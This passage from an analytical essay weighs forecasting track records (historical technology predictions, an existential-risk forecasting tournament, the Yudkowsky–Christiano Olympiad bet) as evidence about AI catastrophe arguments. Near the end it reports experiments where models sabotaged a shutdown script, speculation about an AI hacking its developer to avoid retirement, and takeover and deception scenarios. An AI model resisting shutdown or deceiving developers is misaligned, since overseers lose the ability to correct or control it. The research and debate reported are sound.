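The choice of rule changes the result by 9 to 39 percentage points. Karnofsky's three writers scored between 32 and 47 percent and Luu's futurists between 3 and 10, so a difference in strictness could account for much of the gap. Strictness can't account for all of it, because Yegge still scored 50 percent under Luu's strict rule. Yegge was mostly predicting the next five or ten years of his own industry, which is easier than predicting the future in general.

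Deadlines also affect how forecasts are scored. The State of AI Report, an annual review, makes predictions for the following twelve months and then grades them. In 2023 it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. The graders marked this as a miss a year later, but it subsequently came true. They defend the strict deadline by arguing that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast".

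Karnofsky and Luu also use track records to answer different questions. Karnofsky wants to know whether thinking about the distant future is hopeless, and he thinks a hit rate near 50 percent on bold predictions shows that it isn't. Luu wants to know whose methods to copy. A reader could accept all their numbers and agree with both. Even a 7 percent hit rate might be impressive if the predictions were bold enough, but nobody recorded how likely they seemed when they were made.

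### Why old forecasts teach so little

Muehlhauser reviewed studies like these for Open Philanthropy, hoping to learn how far to trust forecasts of ten years or more. He reports that he couldn't learn much of value from them, including the one his own organisation had paid for.

Vague wording is the most obvious problem. Gordon and Helmer's panel predicted that "reliable weather forecasts" would arrive between 1972 and 1988, but didn't say how accurate a reliable forecast must be. The panel also predicted that soldiers would have light, rocket-type weapons by 1984, although soldiers had carried bazookas since 1942, so Mullins's team assumed it must have misunderstood the prediction. Precise forecasts can also be hard to check. One from 1967 gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the available statistics started at age 15.

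Even when the answers are clear, the score may mean little. Someone who is right half the time has done well if they claimed 50 percent confidence and badly if they claimed 90, and most old forecasters gave no probabilities. They also chose their own questions, and a forecaster can build an excellent record by choosing easy ones, such as whether the world's population will stay above five billion. A fair test would compare the forecasts with a simple alternative, such as a poll of educated people at the time or a straight line through past data, but such comparisons are rare. Muehlhauser doesn't find the random-guess baselines in the 2013 and 2018 studies convincing.

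He doubts that most of the forecasters had much reason to be accurate, since they seldom planned to check their forecasts later. When one method beats another, the reason is hard to identify. In Mullins's study, for instance, numerical trends may have been the most accurate method because people used them on easier subjects.

Muehlhauser's most specific criticism of Mullins is that the scoring treats every forecast as a claim about when something will first happen. For example, one 1980 forecast was that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000, when the true number was about 6.15 billion. The population passed 6.35 billion around 2003, so the forecast is a success under the 30 percent rule. If the population had stopped growing at 6.3 billion, the same small error would have counted as an event that never happened. This weakens the finding that most failures were about whether something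 would happen, because some of the 187 events scored as never happening may be quantities that fell slightly short.

Muehlhauser most trusts the research of the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who asked experts precise questions about politics and economics and scored their probabilities. Muehlhauser found that accuracy fell less over longer horizons than he expected, although people often cite the research as showing that experts do no better than chance beyond five years. Very few of the ten-year questions had come due when Tetlock published his main results in 2005.

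### The cases in four cells

The historical cases have most of these faults, and they also come from famous forecasters. Their one advantage over the large collections is that the same person usually forecast both an endpoint and a path. The table counts dates as part of the path.

| Forecast | Kind of claim | Endpoint | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley, 1809: families will travel by air | Adoption | Right | Wrong |
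| Wilbur Wright, 1900–01: people can fly | Feasibility | Right | Wrong |
| Wells, 1901: a successful aeroplane | Feasibility | Right | Wrong |
| Haldane, 1923: wind as a major source of power | Adoption | Right | Wrong |
| Churchill, 1931: meat without the animal | Feasibility | Right | Wrong |
| Szilard, 1933–34: a nuclear chain reaction | Feasibility | Right | Wrong |
| Bush, 1945: a personal library on a desk | Adoption | Right | Wrong |
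| Turing, 1950: a machine that passes for human | Feasibility | Right | Wrong |
| Bhabha, 1955: controlled fusion | Feasibility | Right | Wrong |
| Simon and Newell, 1957: machine chess, theorems and music | Feasibility | Right | Wrong |
| Licklider, 1965: the library on a networked screen | Adoption | Right | Wrong |
| Kay, 1972: the notebook-sized computer | Adoption | Right | Wrong |
| General Magic, 1990s: the hand-held communicator | Adoption | Right | Wrong |
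| Atomic Energy Commission, 1962: half of US electricity | Adoption | Wrong | Right |
| Concorde's makers, 1967: 350 sales | Adoption | Wrong | Right |
| Genome project leaders, around 2000: routine genetic medicine | Consequence | Wrong | Right |
| Kurzweil, 2008: solar meets all energy needs | Adoption | Wrong | Right |
| Kokotajlo, 2021: an internet split by politics | Consequence | Wrong | Right |
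| Gordon and Helmer's panel, 1964: gene therapy | Feasibility | Right | Right |
| Moore, 1965: home computers and portable phones | Adoption | Right | Right |
| Friedmann and Roblin, 1972: gene therapy for some diseases | Feasibility | Right | Right |
| Newcomb, 1901–03: no practical aeroplane | Feasibility | Wrong | Wrong |
| Wells, 1901: flight won't change transport | Adoption | Wrong | Wrong |
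| Haldane, 1923: most babies from artificial wombs | Adoption | Wrong | Wrong |
| Vidal, 1933: an aeroplane for the price of a car | Adoption | Wrong | Wrong |
| Powers and Power, 1967: up to 1,200 supersonic airliners | Adoption | Wrong | Wrong |
| Atomic Energy Commission, early 1970s: 1,000 gigawatts | Adoption | Wrong | Wrong |
| Optics experts, late 1970s: no lines under 1.4 microns | Feasibility | Wrong | Wrong |
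| Negroponte, 2005: a $100 laptop for every poor child | Adoption | Wrong | Wrong |
| International Energy Agency, 2010: 180 gigawatts of solar in 2024 | Adoption | Wrong | Wrong |

Soddy and Strauss are missing because they said almost nothing about the path. Yudkowsky, Moravec, Aschenbrenner and the authors of "AI 2027" are missing because their endpoints are still open. The totals are:

| | Path right | Path wrong |
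|---|---|---|
| **Endpoint right** | 3 | 13 |
| **Endpoint wrong** | 5 | 9 |

Thirteen cases favour the claim that endpoints are easier to forecast, and five count against it. If each of the 18 were a coin toss, a split at least this favourable would happen about one time in 20. But Cayley, Churchill, Turing, Bhabha, and Simon and Newell all expected their endpoints too soon. If we count that as getting the endpoint wrong, these five cases move to the bottom right and the score becomes eight to five, which could easily be luck. Either lead could also arise solely because the cases are famous ones.

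The kind of claim makes a bigger difference. Nine of the forecasts were that people would be able to do something, and all nine eventually came true. Newcomb and the optics experts each forecast that something couldn't be done, and both forecasts were wrong. Only seven of the 19 claims about adoption and consequences were right. Among those 19, six cases favour the claim that endpoints are easier and five count against it, which is no real difference. The perfect record of the nine is less impressive because forecasts counted as correct even if they missed their deadlines. Still, the forecasts of Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein show the same difference between kinds of claim, in a sample that includes many failures.

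Of the five forecasters who got only the path right, the Atomic Energy Commission, Concorde's makers and the genome scientists were largely forecasting their own projects, while Kurzweil and Kokotajlo were extending technical trends. All five were wrong about outcomes that depended on other people, such as airlines, utilities, patients and voters. Most of those who were right about adoption, like Bush and Licklider, had forecast a use rather than a particular device.

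People usually got the path wrong, whether they got the endpoint right (13 of 16 cases, or 81 percent) or wrong (9 of 14, or 64 percent). With so few cases, the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

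## Tests of near-term accuracy among people who forecast AI risk

Few of the earlier forecasters gave probabilities, and fewer still made enough forecasts to score. The evidence is better for AI, because since 2022 researchers have asked the same people about both the next few years and the rest of the century. Nobody can score the answers about 2100 yet, but many of the short-range questions now have answers, so researchers can check whether the people who did well on them worry more or less about AI than the others.

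### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how to forecast better, ran a contest for 169 people. About half were *superforecasters*, people with a measured record of unusually accurate short-range forecasts. The rest were experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or threats to humanity in general. The institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and arguments that persuaded others.

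Four months of argument hardly changed anyone's mind about AI. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues report that the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12 percent and 2.13 percent.

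By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the institute scored the forecasts on those questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probability each group assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
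|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both expected much slower progress than occurred. The superforecasters' median date for the Olympiad medal was 2035, 13 years away, and the experts' was 2030, 8 years away. It took three years. In an earlier experiment, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI experts and superforecasters both guessed too low, and that the true score on the MATH benchmark was far out in the tail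 of their predictions.

The experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The same improvements in language models lay behind all four results, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four independent ones. Multiplying the ratios, which gives about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour, therefore overstates the evidence for the experts.

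Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, whereas they had underestimated it in AI. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 320,000 tonnes and the experts 600,000. The experts expected faster change than the superforecasters in both fields, so their forecasts were more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology.

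### Why the overall scores came out level

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts working in their own fields were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups in the tournament differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. The questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy and carbon capture as well as AI, which may explain why this result seems at odds with the table above.

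A single AI surprise has little effect on a forecaster's average score. Under squared error, a forecaster who gave the Olympiad medal a 2.3 percent chance loses 0.95 points, and one who gave it 8.6 percent loses 0.84. Averaged over 38 questions, the difference is 0.003 points per question.

Members of the public did far worse than either group. They scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the level of the bottom 3 percent. But the typical participant did not beat either of two simple rules, predicting no change or extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about a standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not the trend rule.

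The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Someone who always expects little change will score well on such questions, so they are a poor test of the ability to foresee an upheaval, the kind of change at issue in the dispute about AI.

### Accuracy and worry

The institute also compared each participant's short-range accuracy with their estimates of long-range risk. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant, so the tournament results don't show that better short-range forecasters were more or less worried about long-range risk.

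The tournament would probably have revealed a strong link between accuracy and worry about AI, but it might have missed a weak one. With 169 people, luck alone produces a correlation stronger than 0.15, positive or negative, about one time in twenty. Noise in the accuracy scores also weakens the measured correlation. If half the variation in the scores is luck, a true correlation of 0.3 will show up as 0.3 × √0.5, or about 0.21. And since the scores mix AI with hydrogen and bioweapons, they don't show whether people who are good at forecasting AI in particular are more worried about it.

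As a group, the experts predicted the AI results more accurately and were also more worried about extinction. Their accuracy doesn't necessarily favour the worried side, because expecting fast progress is different from expecting that progress to kill people. Someone could easily have been right about MMLU and still think advanced AI will be harmless.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. These participants also overestimated how worried other people were. Karger and colleagues think people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when no result will show that they were wrong.

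That may be right, but someone who sincerely believes Yudkowsky and Soares's claim, that the endpoint is clear and the path is not, would also make ordinary forecasts for 2025 and extreme ones for 2100. We would expect this pattern whether the claim is true or an excuse, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

The next large batch of questions comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and the experts 9 percent.

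### The Mathematical Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky has one scored forecast against a named opponent. Paul Christiano, who used to lead research on aligning language models at OpenAI, expects AI to transform the world more gradually than Yudkowsky does. In late 2021, they looked for a near-term event about which their predictions differed.

Yudkowsky and Christiano found it surprisingly hard to identify a near-term disagreement they could bet on. Yudkowsky named several events that he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling over a four-year period before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but he pointed out that Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet before 2045 unless the world ended. They also looked for an event that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could make a surprising prediction of his own,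 but they found no clean disagreement that would be settled in time.

They ended up with the Olympiad, a contest in which the world's best school students get six problems over two days. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that an AI would reach the gold standard in one of the four contests from 2022 to 2025. Yudkowsky had said at least 16 percent. (Neither expected it to happen, so this was a disagreement about how surprised to be.)

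One can score the bet by asking how much more probability one man gave to the result than the other. Statisticians often measure this ratio in bits, where one bit is a factor of two:

- gold medal: log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit in Yudkowsky's favour
- no gold medal: log₂(0.92 / 0.84) = 0.13 bits in Christiano's favour

The two possible outcomes differ so much as evidence because both men expected failure, so a failure would have done little to favor one outlook over the other. An observer who initially trusted the two outlooks equally would give Yudkowsky's a weight of 67 percent after a gold medal, but would have raised Christiano's to only 52 percent after a failure. Christiano would have needed seven or eight such wins to offset one of Yudkowsky's.

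In July 2025, OpenAI and Google each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems, just enough for a gold medal. It was initially unclear whether OpenAI's announcement met the bet's terms, but Christiano later confirmed that Yudkowsky had won.

The superforecasters fare worse than Christiano by this measure. They put the probability of a gold medal by 2025 at only 2.3 percent, so Yudkowsky's 16 percent beats theirs by a factor of seven, or 2.8 bits, though they answered later in 2022, with one fewer Olympiad to go. Yudkowsky's forecast was not very unusual, however. One reader of the bet thought that most people working in deep learning would have gone higher than 16 percent. Christiano replied that this made him uneasy, because he would have preferred Yudkowsky to be the one with the unusual opinion.

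### What Christiano said he would learn

In 2022, Christiano wrote down in advance how losing his bet with Yudkowsky would change his forecasts, which forecasters rarely do. A gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25 percent to perhaps 40, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very sudden leap in what AI can do, from 30 percent to perhaps 50. Each change roughly doubles the odds. He would raise the second because a medal would suggest that progress depends more on where people choose to put their effort than on slow and steady improvement in machine learning. He added that losing would be some evidence for Yudkowsky's view that the future is hard to predict, since it would mean his error bars were too narrow.

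But he called the bet mostly a brute test of an intuition and listed its limits. He had never worked on automated theorem proving and had almost no trend to extrapolate. Few people had invested in the field, so a sudden advance there would be little evidence about crowded, economically important fields.

He had first written that a win for Yudkowsky should double Yudkowsky's weight relative to his own. After a reader objected that this was far too strong, he moved the remark to a footnote and agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much, because neither man had thought very carefully about the question. The reader's figure was closer to a factor of 1.05. By the time the medal was won, another reader had lost track of which models of the world had produced the disagreement.

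### Five easy problems and a brutal one

Epoch AI, a research group that measures progress in AI, thought the medal itself was much less informative than the excitement suggested. Its *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) relies on difficulty ratings by Evan Chen, a coach of the American team. An Olympiad usually has two easy problems, two medium and two hard. In 2025, five problems were rated 25 or less, which had happened only once since 2000, and the sixth was rated 50, which Chen calls "brutal".

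The AI systems solved the five problems and failed on the sixth. That put their ability somewhere between difficulty ratings of 25 and 50, but people already knew this. In May, Google's Deep Think had solved a problem rated 30 from the American national contest. In 2024, Google's AlphaProof had solved an Olympiad problem rated 40, and with a companion system it scored 28 points, one short of gold. The reliability of the 2025 result impressed Epoch AI, since the models had a single attempt at each problem and wrote five proofs without a logical gap.

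Readers of the original bet foresaw that luck would matter. One, who had served on the jury of a similar contest, observed that in 2015 a set of special-purpose solvers might have solved the five easiest problems without coming close to solving the sixth. The 2025 systems were language models rather than special-purpose solvers, so their success is more impressive than the one he imagined.

The bet is still useful evidence despite Epoch AI's argument, because that argument concerns what someone already following AI closely learned in July 2025. Christiano and Yudkowsky made their forecasts before ChatGPT existed, and most of the progress that surprised people came between the forecast and the medal. The argument does show that a yes-or-no question can leave out most of the information, since nearly everything relevant was visible by the spring of 2025, when the bet was formally still open.

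Christiano's other prediction did better. He had put a 4 percent chance on an AI solving the hardest problem at one of the four Olympiads, and in 2025 every system failed to solve it. *Hurtling through 2026* reports that several AI systems scored full marks a year later. Yudkowsky never gave a probability for the hardest problem, so the two can't be compared on it.

### 421 forecasts for 2025

The tournament's participants forecast up to three years ahead. One-year forecasts by people who follow AI closely have been a good deal more accurate. At the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, and a year later Epoch AI reviewed their answers with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most respondents were fairly new to the field. Half expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters gave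 more than a 10 percent chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as extinction.

| Measure, end of 2025 | At time of forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
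| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters were close on most of the benchmarks but much less accurate on revenue and public opinion. The revenue figure they started from was partly out of date, but this explains only some of the error. Many expected revenue to double or triple, and even tripling the correct starting figure of about $6.4 billion would have given $19 billion, far below the actual revenue. OpenAI also raised its rating of the danger that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, though the forecasters had given this only a 30 percent chance.

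People who were probably more excited about AI than almost anyone underestimated how much customers would pay for it and overestimated how much the public would worry about it. Kokotajlo's 2021 story similarly mixed good technical forecasts with poor social ones.

In this survey, unlike in the tournament, long-run opinions were correlated with short-run forecasts. People who expected human-level machines by 2030 also expected higher benchmark scores in 2025 than people who expected such machines later. The two groups were about equally accurate. Those with later dates did very slightly better, by a margin that could be chance.

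The two opinions aren't necessarily linked, either. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of "AI 2027", and Ege Erdil, who expects human-level AI to take decades. They disagree largely about how much one can infer about real work from a benchmark score. Two such people could agree on every number in the table and still disagree just as much about when human-level AI will arrive.

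### Eleven sceptics and eleven worriers

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute looked for near-term questions that would settle some of the disagreement about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 people who thought AI was very unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who thought it a serious danger. They defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction or a collapse of civilisation lasting at least a million years.

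The participants spent eight weeks reading, arguing online and talking in pairs. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worrier 31. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed. The sceptics' median estimate had risen from 0.10 to 0.12 percent, and the worriers' had fallen from 25 to 20 percent. Three of the six worriers who lowered their estimates gave a reason unrelated to the sceptics, that governments and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4.

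Participants came up with about 250 ideas for questions, nearly all about events before 2030, and made forecasts on the most promising. For each, they estimated the chance of a "yes" and the risk of catastrophe if the answer was yes. The researchers calculated the risk after a "no" from those answers. The table shows the medians for some of the questions.

| By 2030 | Chance of yes: worriers | Chance of yes: sceptics | Worriers' risk if yes / no | Sceptics' risk if yes / no |
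|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that an AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25% / 23% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds about the risk | 20% | 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their minds about the risk | 30% | 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
| War between major powers | 11.5% | 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| AI speeds up American economic growth | 25% | 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
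| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% | 20% | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.10% |

The question in the first row was among the most effective at reducing disagreement between the two sides. Learning the answer would narrow a typical pair's disagreement from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points on average, or by about 5 percent. A finding that AI can copy itself would raise the median sceptic's estimate of the risk from 0.1 percent to only 1 percent, and sceptics thought such a finding very unlikely.

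Progress in mathematics would hardly change either side's estimate of AI risk. The sceptics gave a 20 percent chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the worriers gave 10 percent. By their own answers, if AI did solve such problems by then, the median sceptic would put the risk at 0.12 percent and the median worrier at 20 percent, slightly lower than if it did not.

The sceptics could not expect to change their forecasts much, because a person's probability today has to equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone at 0.1 percent can therefore expect at most a one-in-ten chance of reaching 1 percent, because even if they fell to zero in every other case, the average would already be 0.1 percent. The worriers could expect much larger changes under the same rule, but they mostly cared about different questions,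 which concerned research on making AI safe.

Each side's most informative question, or nearly so, was whether people like themselves would change their minds, which is rather discouraging. But this doesn't necessarily reflect tribalism, because if someone whose judgement you trust has changed their mind by 2030, they have probably seen something important, even if you can't say in 2023 what it will be.

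The 5 percent figure comes from only 22 people, whom the researchers chose because they disagreed, and it covers one question at a time. Several surprises together might have a much larger effect, but nobody asked about combinations. The group may also have missed better questions, and the two sides can interpret the same question differently. When asked to imagine an AI that resists being shut down, a worried forecaster may picture it defying a government, while a sceptic may picture a laboratory demonstration that only technically meets the definition.

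The two sides' forecasts were much closer over longer periods. The sceptics' median probability that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important thinking by 2100 was 90 percent, and the worriers' was 88. When asked about the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, including a halving of the population or widespread misery, the sceptics gave a 30 percent chance and the worriers 40. But the worriers' median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Much of their disagreement is therefore about timing, although the wider definition of disaster also narrowed the gap.

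## What near-term predictions can show about AI risk arguments

In the discussion under *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy*, a post from May 2024, Matthew Barnett argued that a model of the world good enough to justify confidence in catastrophe should also yield new predictions about the years before it, so that other people can check the model. He knew of no major prediction of this kind from MIRI in twenty years that had come true, and he said this made its theories look unfalsifiable. He puts the chance of doom this century below 20 percent, against the more than 80 percent that he attributes to several people at MIRI.

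Barnett repeated the charge in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), written with two colleagues at Mechanize, a company that works on automating jobs with AI and so has a commercial interest in the question. They accept that it would be unreasonable to ask Yudkowsky and Soares for a working example of an unfriendly superintelligence. But they think a theory about what current training methods produce should predict something about the systems companies have already trained. They complain that Yudkowsky and Soares foresaw neither language models nor how easily companies would get them to behave in a friendly way, and then said their theory had been compatible with both.

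### Replies to the charge

Yudkowsky thinks the endpoint is easier to predict than the path to it. One participant in the 2024 discussion thought that, for AI, this depends on whether lessons from current systems also hold for later ones. ChatGPT is evidence against a forecast about self-improving superintelligence only if it is a good guide to how people will build one. Someone replied that it probably is, since a self-improving AI would most likely start as a huge neural network that understands human concepts.

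Another defender compared the critics to people who judge a theory of Go by a move in a chess game. The defender argued that a theory about the world after human-level AI shouldn't lose credit for being uninformative about the world before it, or gain credit from good predictions about today's models. This position is consistent, but anyone who relies on it can't use misbehaving chatbots as evidence of danger.

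Other defenders object to the word "unfalsifiable". If a worried forecaster and an optimist both expect powerful AI agents by 2030, nothing that happens before then will show which of them is right, and the optimist's theory is just as untestable as the worrier's. MIRI made a bold prediction in the 2000s, when most people did not expect human-level AI in their lifetimes, and that prediction now looks good. One defender was frustrated that people had first denied that such AI was coming, then accepted it, and then dismissed the rest of the argument as unfalsifiable. A critic replied that the successful prediction wasn't specific to MIRI, since Ray Kurzweil also expected powerful AI and thought it would go well.

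One defender of these arguments said he expected AI to look great until it exploded. An AI researcher replied that a theory compatible with anything before the explosion becomes less credible relative to one that makes sharper predictions. For example, if a vague theory gives each of ten outcomes a 10 percent chance and a sharp one gives 50 percent to the outcome that occurs, the odds of the sharp theory relative to the vague one rise fivefold. This reasoning is correct, but the defender made a prediction too. He expected much the same near future as the researcher, so both deserve the same credit for it.

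### Where the asteroid will be next month

Another participant, whose position was between Barnett's and his opponents', argued that a true theory about a later time can't predict everything in between, but usually makes some predictions specific to that theory. An astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can say where in the sky it will appear beforehand, but not what colour it is. People who correctly predicted that Covid would infect millions within five months also had an estimate for two months, but couldn't say how hard it would be to make a vaccine.

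An epidemic forecast shows how such a theory also implies near-term predictions. Suppose there are 1,000 cases and a forecaster expects about 8 million in five months, at a steady rate of growth. That requires 13 doublings in 150 days, or one every eleven and a half days. There should then be about 37,000 cases after two months. A count of 3,000 at that point would be evidence against the forecast, three months before its deadline.

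In both examples, the same process drives the early and late stages. Yudkowsky and Soares think that with AI there is a break between the two. AIs are at first too weak to kill everyone or to stop people changing their goals, but a superintelligence that tried to kill everyone would succeed. Methods that engineers could test only on weak systems would therefore have to work the first time on a strong one. If AIs behave differently once they can overpower humanity, their earlier good behaviour does not help predict what they will do then.

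Barnett and colleagues doubt that the break is so sharp. They point out that Microsoft is already too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but far too weak to take over the world, and they expect AIs to pass through a similar range, in which people can notice and fix problems. Yudkowsky and Soares respond with a story about enslaved dragons that will roast their owners once fully grown, however slowly they grow. Barnett and colleagues answer that nobody knows anything about how dragons mature. This disagreement about continuity explains much of the disagreement about falsifiability, because a gradual transition would have more intermediate points for the theory to predict.

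Critics have tried to infer predictions from MIRI's older ideas. MIRI long stressed how hard it is to specify human goals to a machine. One critic thought this implied that GPT-4 would be very hard to turn into a useful assistant, yet fairly simple training on human ratings was enough. A defender replied that he would have expected GPT-4 to behave as it does. He expects this kind of training to break down in opaque systems that act independently and understand their own situation well, and he doesn't expect the failure to look like a machine taking instructions too literally. He gave no date, but he named conditions that people can look for.

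Shutdown resistance provides a second test. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AIs would try to avoid being switched off, because a machine that is off can't achieve its goals. Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, later found that some models sabotaged a shutdown script while solving maths problems, and cited Omohundro. Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of AI models, described a follow-up in which a colleague read the models' reasoning and found Omohundro's argument there, that they couldn't finish the problems if they were shut down. But the models stopped resisting when the instructions said that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing, so the resistance doesn't look like a stubborn drive. Someone involved in Palisade's tests replied that some models had resisted even after many explicit instructions.

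A page on Arbital, a website written in large part by Yudkowsky, predicted that AIs would start reasoning about how to prevent shutdown once they understood that they were programs running on a computer. In 2025, a critic observed that Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to understand this, and asked whether anyone would predict that it would hack into Anthropic to avoid retirement. A defender replied that a clever system would know the attempt would fail and choose another strategy. That may be true, but then AIs' obedience can't be used to test the prediction until they are strong enough to succeed.

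### A worked example

Someone in the 2024 discussion noticed that MIRI seemed to have grown more confident over the years. If observations had caused this, then different observations would have made MIRI less confident, so the theory must have been testable all along. The same rule binds the critics. If they say that the theory predicts nothing before the disaster, they can't also count ChatGPT's good behaviour against it. (People can also become more confident because they think of a new argument, so growing confidence alone doesn't prove that a theory has passed a test.)

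The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another. To update, one multiplies the old odds by it:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose an observer gives a 20 percent chance of being correct, or odds of 1 to 4, to the argument that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. The probabilities below are invented.

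| Observation | Chance if the argument is right | Chance if it is wrong | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A milestone that both sides expected | 60% | 60% | 1 | 20% |
| A milestone that surprised both sides | 10% | 10% | 1 | 20% |
| AIs deceive their developers | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| AIs never deceive their developers | 10% | 40% | 0.25 | 6% |

A milestone that surprises everyone equally is no evidence for or against the argument. The last two rows show the two possible results of a single test. The observer expects to see deception with probability 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 66 percent, so the weighted average of the two later beliefs is 0.66 × 27 + 0.34 × 6, or about 20 percent, the same as the starting belief. An observer who would raise their belief to 27 percent after seeing deception must therefore be willing to lower it to 6 percent after not seeing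 it.

A successful prediction can also affect belief in the argument indirectly, by giving people more reason to trust the forecaster. Suppose the observer gives Yudkowsky a 50 percent chance of being a good judge of near-term AI progress, and raises that to 67 percent if he wins the Olympiad bet. Suppose the observer would also give his argument a 35 percent chance of being right if he were a good judge of what superintelligence will do, and 5 percent if he weren't. How much the win raises the observer's belief in the argument then depends on how strongly good judgement about near-term progress is correlated with good judgement about superintelligence.

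| How far skill carries over | Belief before the bet | Belief after it |
|---|---|---|
| Completely: good near-term judges are always good judges of superintelligence, and others never are | 20% | 25% |
| Slightly: 60% of good near-term judges are also good judges of superintelligence, against 40% of others | 20% | 21% |
| Not at all | 20% | 20% |

The change in belief equals the change in trust, times the carry-over, times the difference that good judgement about superintelligence would make. For the middle row, this is 0.167 × 0.2 × 0.3, or one percentage point. Past forecasts suggest that the carry-over from technical predictions to consequences is small. The leaders of the Human Genome Project and Daniel Kokotajlo were good at predicting the technical steps but much worse at predicting the effects of those steps on medicine or politics.

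Failed predictions work in the same way. Yudkowsky was wrong about who would build advanced AI and how. This lowers trust in him, but most of that loss may not carry over to his argument about what a superintelligence would want. His mistake would count directly against that argument if the argument depended on one small program improving itself to superhuman level within weeks. Yudkowsky and Soares say it doesn't depend on a sudden leap. Some readers who share part of their worry disagree, because a gradual rise would give people time to build defences with the help of slightly weaker AIs.

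### Benchmark scores and arrival dates

High benchmark scores are weak evidence about whether superintelligence would be deadly, because people who expect it to cure diseases also expect high scores. One reader of MIRI's first blog post, from 2007, listed what it implied an AI could do, including making money, being charismatic and proving the Riemann hypothesis. These were good predictions, but both the argument for catastrophe and the hopes of people who want to build superintelligence depend on intelligence being powerful.

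High scores on near-term predictions can still raise someone's estimate of the overall risk of catastrophe. Suppose someone thinks a superintelligence would have a 20 percent chance of killing everyone, and a run of high scores raises their estimate of the chance that anyone builds one this century from 50 to 80 percent. Their estimate of the overall risk rises from 10 to 16 percent, even though they find the argument that a superintelligence would kill everyone no more convincing. The same scores would be strong evidence against the view that AI will stall well short of human ability.

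The date superintelligence arrives is mostly a test of the people who predicted one. Kokotajlo and his co-authors will lose some credibility if it hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, but Yudkowsky and Soares named no date. An early arrival might still make catastrophe somewhat more likely by leaving less time for safety research.

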